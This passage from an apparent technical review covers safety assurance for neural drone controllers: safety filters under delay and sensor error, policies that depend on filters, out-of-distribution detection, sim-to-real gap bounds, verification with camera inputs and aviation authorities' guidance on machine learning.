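In the same flights, the filter ran on a laptop on the ground 20 times a second. About 80 milliseconds passed between a measurement and the drone's response, so the filter predicted the drone's state that far ahead. The predicted backup path still lost its proof of safety in 2.8% of steps, because the delay, thrust and motor response did not match the model exactly. A safety margin around each obstacle helped keep the drone at least 17 cm clear of all of them. Tscholl and colleagues suggest that a proven bound on the model mismatch could extend the guarantee to the real drone.

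For the braking drone, a delay of 80 milliseconds would use up 0.8 m, twice the distance h allows. If the monitor checks only 20 times a second, the drone can also travel up to half a metre after h reaches zero before the monitor detects it.

Wind can break a guarantee in a similar way. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a drone's acceleration within the limits set for each cell of a maze. Some flights with perturbed starts and a sideways gust left their planned cells even though every command satisfied its constraint.

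Measurement errors require an additional margin. If the drone may be 0.2 m closer to the wall than it appears and 0.3 m/s faster, the monitor must allow for both errors and start braking at 12.40 m instead of 11.51 m. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a real hallway flight in which the drone satisfied its original constraints throughout, but h occasionally fell slightly below zero. The paper attributes this to modelling errors and changing observations.

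A margin does not help if the position estimate is badly wrong. When the Delft team's accelerometer overloaded, a filter that shared the policy's position estimate would have received the same false position. Tscholl and colleagues, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, and the team that tested the fourth-order filter all used motion-capture cameras to locate their drones, so their flights provide little evidence about such failures.

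### Moving obstacles and limited sight

A moving obstacle adds its own travel to the stopping distance. The drone needs up to 2.26 seconds to stop, including the delay. An obstacle approaching at 2 m/s covers 4.5 m in that time, so the drone has to start braking 16 m away. The obstacle can still hit the drone while it hovers, so the backup has to move aside instead of stopping. A filter can handle moving obstacles only if the engineer assumes a maximum speed for them.

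The drone also needs to detect the obstacle in time. If its camera detects obstacles reliably only up to 8 m away, the braking drone can't safely fly faster than 8.3 m/s.

Zhang and colleagues trained their policy only among fixed obstacles, then tested it with the filter among dense moving ones. It succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated flights, and most failures occurred when an obstacle approached from outside the camera's view. In a much easier test, the real drone completed all ten flights past a single obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s.

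### Policies that lean on the filter

A filter added after training can leave a policy unable to do its task. In the maze tests, a policy trained without the filter stopped short of the goal when the filter was active. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) describes a trade-off in which adding the filter afterwards makes training more efficient, while using it throughout makes training safer.

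A policy trained with a safety filter can come to depend on it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this on a simulated figure-eight path, with a maximum score of 250. In some versions, training also subtracted a penalty for every correction the filter made.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
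| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a heavy penalty, the policy kept its score when the filter was off, but it still broke some constraints. The group recommends keeping the filter on.

Gadipudi and colleagues found the same dependence in simulated teams of three vehicles crossing each other's paths. A policy trained by a standard algorithm with a filter in place collided in 98.3% of episodes when it flew without the filter. During training, the filter had replaced many different unsafe commands with the same safe one, so the policy never encountered the results of the unsafe commands.

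*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that a policy trained and flown with the same filter always on can eventually perform as well as one trained with the constraints in mind. But such a policy offers little protection if the filter fails.

A central filter is also harder to run for a large team. It needs every vehicle's state and intended command, and in Gadipudi and colleagues' tests its computing time rose from 0.3 milliseconds for three vehicles to 16.9 for twenty. They therefore trained policies to imitate the filter, and included artificial near-collisions that rarely occur when the filter is on during training. Without a filter, the policies that used only local observations had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes of the tasks they were trained on. The group also flew three or five Crazyflies at a time without a filter, and in 17 of 18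 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

Gadipudi and colleagues prove that the policy's imitation errors do not build up if a vehicle controls its velocity directly. If the policy never makes h fall more than ν faster than the filter allows, h stays above −ν/α. With α = 1 per second and a safety margin of 10 cm, ν must stay below 0.1 m/s. A worst-case guarantee requires a bound on ν in every reachable state, which again requires verifying the network. The drones control their acceleration, and the corresponding bound for them was too loose, so the group relied on tests.

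### Handing over in unfamiliar conditions

A filter checks whether a command is safe given its estimate of the surroundings, but not whether the policy's inputs resemble those in training. An out-of-distribution detector does the latter by scoring how unusual each input is. It might compare the network's internal values with those recorded in training, or measure how much several separately trained networks disagree. A score above a threshold triggers the backup.

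A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms. At 30 images a second, a detector with false alarms on 0.1% of images would interrupt a ten-minute flight about 18 times. Waiting for ten alarms in a row removes most isolated errors but takes a third of a second, in which the braking drone covers 3.3 m. The backup would then have to begin with 14.8 m to spare.

The consequences of a missed detection depend on what else protects the drone. If a filter with its own distance sensor is active, it still forces braking 11.51 m from the wall. Without one, a drone that detects the problem only 8 m from the wall hits it at 5.3 m/s or more if it brakes at 4.5 m/s². A filter that uses the same camera as the policy may not help either, because neither can detect a glass wall that is missing from the depth image.

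Suppose 1% of flights meet unfamiliar conditions, and the policy crashes in 20% of those flights but in only one in 10,000 of the rest. Without a detector, it crashes in about 21 of every 10,000 flights. If a detector catches 90% of the unfamiliar flights in time and the backup always works, the number of crashes falls to about three, two of which come from missed detections.

Engineers can set the false-alarm rate using conformal prediction on data from familiar flights. The 90% detection rate is much harder to justify, because measuring it requires examples of the unfamiliar conditions, and a detector that recognizes fog may still miss glass.

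## From the verified model to the real aircraft

If a sensor misses a glass wall, the guarantee from a proof can fail, as can the guarantee from a filter. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) verified networks that steer a small racing car, then drove the car along a real hallway with reflective surfaces. Although the car is a ground vehicle, the study is a rare direct test of whether a machine behaves as a proof about its learned policy predicts.

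### A verified racing car in a hallway

The car, from the F1/10 competition, measures distances with LiDAR rays. The network turns these distances into a steering angle ten times a second. The throttle stays fixed, which limits the car to about 2.4 m/s. The group trained the network by reinforcement learning, with 10 points for each step without a crash and −100 for a crash. A small penalty for sharp steering on straight stretches made the network smoother and easier to verify.

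The property required the car, starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the hallway, to drive for seven seconds, through a right-angle turn, without coming within 30 cm of a wall. The model had four state variables for the car and a formula for the length of each ray. A ray that meets a wall d metres away at an angle φ from the perpendicular has length d/cos φ. For a wall 0.75 m away, this is 4.32 m at 80 degrees and 4.79 m at 81, so one degree of uncertainty in the car's heading can make the reading uncertain by almost half a metre. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, so the verifier has to check both cases.

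The verifier, Verisig, used Taylor models and divided the starting strip into slices half a centimetre wide or less. It could not handle the scanner's full 1,081 rays, so the group trained 12 networks that used only 21. Verisig proved the property for ten of them, taking an average of 1 to 6.5 hours per slice. It nearly finished one proof with 41 rays and finished none with 61. Verisig spent only about a tenth of the computing time on the network and the rest on the car and its LiDAR.

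Each of the 12 networks then made ten real runs in the hallway with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. The table gives the number of runs without a crash.

| Networks | Reflective surfaces covered | Unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with a proof | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two without a proof | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

If the model had been exact, the networks with a proof would not have crashed and would have stayed 30 cm from the walls. The group counted any run without contact as safe, even if the car came closer than that. The crashes happened because some of the scanner's rays bounced off a shiny surface and never returned, so the scanner registered open space. Covering the surfaces removed most of these faults, but not all. When the car stood still, more than 90% of the rays that did return were within 5 cm of the model's prediction.

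Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the surroundings resemble the model. Their results show that the model described the covered hallway well. But the two networks without a proof did as well there as the verified ones, so having a proof did not predict safer behaviour there.

In the unmodified hallway, one verified network crashed in all ten runs, while others crashed only once. The networks that Verisig verified in half-centimetre slices completed 52 of 70 runs. Others could be verified only in thinner slices because their path depended sharply on the starting point, and these completed 12 of 30. A sensitive network may be harder to verify and more easily disrupted by a missing ray. However, one training algorithm produced most of the networks verified in half-centimetre slices and another produced all of those that needed thinner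 ones, so the algorithm may explain the difference.

The group reproduced the fault in simulation. With five rays missing near the turn, four of the networks drove safely in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. The same four had completed 0, 4, 9 and 9 of their ten real runs each. A new proof could therefore include missing rays, but it would need a network that tolerates them, and the group could not train one with the algorithms it used.

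Drone research has mostly studied verification and transfer to real aircraft separately. Kessler and colleagues proved properties of a glider that exists only in simulation. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) measured transfer to a real drone by trial. It reports that the policy's deepest intrusion into an obstacle averaged 0.1 mm per flight in the training simulator and 18.8 mm in a more detailed one, where the worst of 100 flights intruded by 97 mm. The real quadrotor then reached all 12 of its goals and intruded on an obstacle once, by 8 cm. The paper suggests enlarging obstacles during training to compensate for the difference. A margin of 97 mm would have covered these flights, but the 100 simulated flights support only the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that at most 3% of further ones would exceed it.

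### Adding the measured gap to the model

Enlarging an obstacle allows for the gap at the end of the calculation. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, put it into the model instead. They bring the real robot to a random state, give it a random command, and measure the distance between where it ends up and where the model predicted. The largest error in N trials is Λ, and the corrected model is

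xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) + dₜ, with ‖dₜ‖ ≤ Λ,

where f is the original model, u the command and d an unknown disturbance. Choosing Λ is a scenario problem with one adjustable number. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, at most a share ε of new errors from the same distribution exceed it.

The group tried this on small ground robots in Georgia Tech's Robotarium and on a four-legged robot. For the Robotarium, 600 trials gave an error bound Λ of 0.198, which covers at least 99.5% of errors with 95% confidence. For the four-legged robot, 100 trials gave a bound that covers 97%. The group then tested controllers on the corrected models in simulated obstacle courses until 300 random runs supported a success rate of at least 99%. On the real robots, the chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 further runs in the Robotarium and all ten with the four-legged robot, though ten successes in ten runs are still compatible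 with a failure rate of 26%.

A reachability program could treat the same bound like a range of gusts. If Λ is 10 cm, the drone that halves its sideways offset every second eventually settles within 20 cm of its line. The 20 cm limit is certain for every disturbance up to Λ, but the claim that real disturbances stay below Λ comes from trials and is probabilistic.

The 99.5% also applies to single steps, so a whole flight is less likely than a single step to stay within the bound. An engineer can make the figure apply to whole flights by recording the largest error in each of 600 complete flights.

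The measured gap between the model and the aircraft also depends on the distribution of positions and commands used to test it. Random ones may seldom include hard braking beside an obstacle, when the model's accuracy matters most. The surroundings can also change the gap. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports that its measured gap could be used to distinguish between environments.

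Akella and colleagues drew a new random disturbance at every simulated step, so errors in different directions tended to cancel. If a drone is heavier than its model assumes, the error is in the same direction at every step and doesn't cancel. With Λ at 10 cm, a constant disturbance leaves the drone 20 cm off its line, while independent random ones leave it about 7 cm off (root mean square). In the Robotarium, a worst-case calculation would have been useless. The robots move less than 7 mm in one step of 0.033 s, but a disturbance of 0.198, if it were all in position, would shift them by almost 20 cm. The 0.198 combines metres with radians of heading, and heading probably accounts for much of it.

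### Making the gap smaller

A more accurate model leaves less error for the disturbance term to cover. *Task-Driven Closed-Loop Design Optimization of Passively Morphing Quadrotors* (2026) compares 50 simulated and 50 real flights of a quadrotor through a 20 cm gap. Just after the crossing, the simulator underestimated the typical peak turning rate by 15% and the typical peak tilt by 42%. The real vehicle was 20% heavier than the simulated one, its inertias differed by 10% to 18%, and its motors responded about 14 milliseconds late. Correcting the simulator's mass, inertia and motor response cut the two errors to 6% and 4%.

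The bound can also vary with the state, so that a large error at high speed does not widen the bound for a drone near hover. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a network γ(x, u) to exceed the model's error at every point on a grid of states and commands. They add a margin to cover the states and commands between grid points, using limits on how quickly both the error and γ can change. If those limits are correct, the bound holds with certainty for every state and command in the range.

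The resulting bound is loose. For a simulated wheeled robot, the network's part of the bound is up to 11 cm per step in one direction and the formula's margin adds about 20 cm, while the robot moves only 30 cm per step at full speed in that direction. The limit on how quickly the error changes is estimated from data, because the equations of the system under test are unknown. That system was a detailed simulator, so the bound does not yet cover real hardware. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) extends the idea to simulators with random behaviour, where the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

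### Proofs for camera input

An engineer can write down the range of a position error, but no exact formula specifies the images a drone's camera can produce. The taxiway and emergency-braking benchmarks replace the camera with a generator network g(x, z), which turns the vehicle's state x and some surrounding conditions z into an image.

In most such generators, z is random noise with no physical meaning, so it is unclear which weather or lighting a proof for every z in a box covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained generators in which each component of z is a physical quantity with a stated range. Their verifier lets z change at every step, so it covers both steady and flickering light.

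They also improved the proof method. On the original grey-image version of the braking problem, where Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 of 10,000 cells open, the new procedure settled every cell:

| Images | Verifier | Proved safe | Crash found | Open | Hours on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, original generator | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, original generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
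| Colour, new generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

More than half of the grey-image proofs needed a backward calculation, which finds the states that could still lead to a crash. The program then shows that the car cannot be in any of those states partway through the run.

For colour images, the group replaced the benchmark's network for estimating distance with a simpler type. In ten hours, the verifier proved 120 cells with the simpler network but only ten with the original type at full size. However, the larger network was more accurate, with an average distance error of 17 cm compared with 38 cm. Choosing a network because it is easy to verify can therefore make the vehicle's perception worse.

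The new colour generator scored 0.82 for structural similarity to frames from a driving simulator, and the old one scored 0.49, where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces. If every real image were known to lie within a small distance of a generated one, the verifier could allow each pixel to vary by that distance. A new obstacle or a patch of glare would still fall outside that range. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a simpler generator that produces exactly one image for each state, which assumes that the same view always looks the same.

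### Rendered scenes and known markings

An engineer can instead scan the place where the drone will fly. Gaussian splatting reconstructs a scene from photographs as a collection of soft coloured blobs. *SOUS VIDE* (2024) describes a drone simulator built this way from video, which renders realistic views from any position within the filmed region. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for calculating upper and lower limits on each pixel's colour as the camera moves anywhere within a stated range. The program handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs.

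Uncertainty about which blob is in front is a major difficulty. Suppose a white blob (brightness 1) and a black one (0) each block 80% of the light from behind. The pixel's brightness is 0.8 if the white blob is in front and 0.16 if the black one is. If the camera's range allows both orders, the pixel's limits must include both values. Setting separate limits for each pixel also allows combinations of pixel values that no real view contains, much as a box around a reachable set includes impossible states.

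These limits could define the set of images used in a proof about a drone's policy. They hold for the reconstructed scene, so the proof would apply to the real one only if the reconstruction is accurate and the scene has not changed since.

For landing, the drone may need to recognise only one object. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) uses markings of known size and shape, such as those on a runway. Before the flight, a program divides the possible camera positions and orientations into boxes and calculates every pixel that the markings could occupy when seen from each box. In flight, it discards the boxes that are inconsistent with the image and narrows the rest. If the assumptions hold, the remaining boxes are certain to contain the true position.

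When a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels squarely faces a marking 30 m wide, the marking appears 100 pixels wide from 300 m. If each edge may be wrong by one pixel, the width is between 98 and 102 pixels and the distance is between 294 and 306 m. A proof about a policy that uses position can then cover that whole interval.

The method assumes a pinhole camera, a known target shape and a limit on the number of wrong pixels. It also assumes that noise never erases pixels along the target's edges. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) reports a related method that runs more than 230 times a second on a desktop graphics processor. Its errors on synthetic images all stayed within the proven bounds. It treats each image separately, so it does not yet use the drone's known motion to rule out more positions.

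In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) use a statistical method for the same task. Their network estimates its own uncertainty about points on the runway, and a consistency check rejects faulty results during the approach.

### From the model to the flight computer

Even if the images and physics are modelled perfectly, the program on the drone may differ from the one in the proof. A verifier may analyse a network in 64-bit arithmetic while the drone runs it in 8-bit. If the braking drone stores distances from 0 to 40 m in 8 bits, its readings move in steps of about 16 cm and can be wrong by 8 cm, so the braking point needs that much extra margin. Rounding the network's weights also changes its commands. The engineer can either verify the rounded network or prove a limit on how far its commands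 differ from the original's and treat that difference as another disturbance.

Compressing a policy into a smaller network requires the same care. Testing ACAS Xu's original table could not establish that the networks trained to reproduce it were safe. The model of the environment used in a proof can also be replaced with a smaller one. To make the taxiway problem manageable, its developers replaced a 2.8-million-parameter image generator with a 232,000-parameter one, so proofs that use the smaller generator cover only the images it can produce.

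The control rate matters because a command stays in force until the next one arrives. Suppose a drone sets its sideways velocity to −1.5 times its offset. After T seconds, an offset x becomes

(1 − 1.5T)x.

When the drone receives a command every second, its offset changes sign and halves each time. If a busy processor stretches the interval to 1.4 seconds, the offset grows by 10% per command and the drone becomes unstable. A proof for one-second intervals doesn't cover this case, so the proof has to include the longest interval the computer can produce.

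Delay can do the same at the correct rate. If each command uses the offset from one second earlier, then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 1.5xₜ₋₁,

and the swings grow by about 22% a second. To cover the delay, the proof must include the earlier offset as another state variable, which makes the calculation larger.

Small drones can have considerable lag in their motors alone. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) gives a time constant of about 0.15 s for a nano-drone's motors, meaning that they complete 63% of a commanded change in that time. The competition's quadrotor benchmark has 0.1 s between commands, and such motors would complete only about half of a commanded change in that interval. CORA's proof assumes that the motors respond instantly. *E2E-Fly* (2026) lists latency among the main sources of the sim-to-real gap, along with inaccurate dynamics and sensor noise.

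A proof that checks the drone's position only at fixed time steps must also cover the flight between them. A drone flying straight at 10 m/s, with checks every 0.1 s, is never more than half a metre from a checked position, so enlarging every obstacle by half a metre is enough to cover the motion between checks. The proof still needs a limit on the error in the calculated positions.

### What aviation authorities ask for

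Civil aviation guidance on machine learning has concentrated on simpler methods than reinforcement learning, which is used to train most drone guidance policies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is non-binding guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with weights that stay fixed after approval, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, which it opened for comment.

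The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and plans but does not list tests that a network must pass. It distinguishes systems fixed before use from those that continue to learn in service, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have worked on a joint development standard, ED-324/ARP6983, and planned its first edition around supervised learning with fixed weights.

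Freezing a policy's weights therefore satisfies only some of these documents' assumptions. A network trained by imitation, like those of ACAS Xu, fits their scope better than a racing policy trained by reinforcement learning, even if both can be verified the same way.

EASA's concept paper treats formal methods as one possible way, alongside testing, to show that a network is robust, but does not require them. In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace examined their use in a joint project called ForMuLA, using a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component as the example. This is a much easier case than a guidance policy, because each command a policy issues changes its next input.
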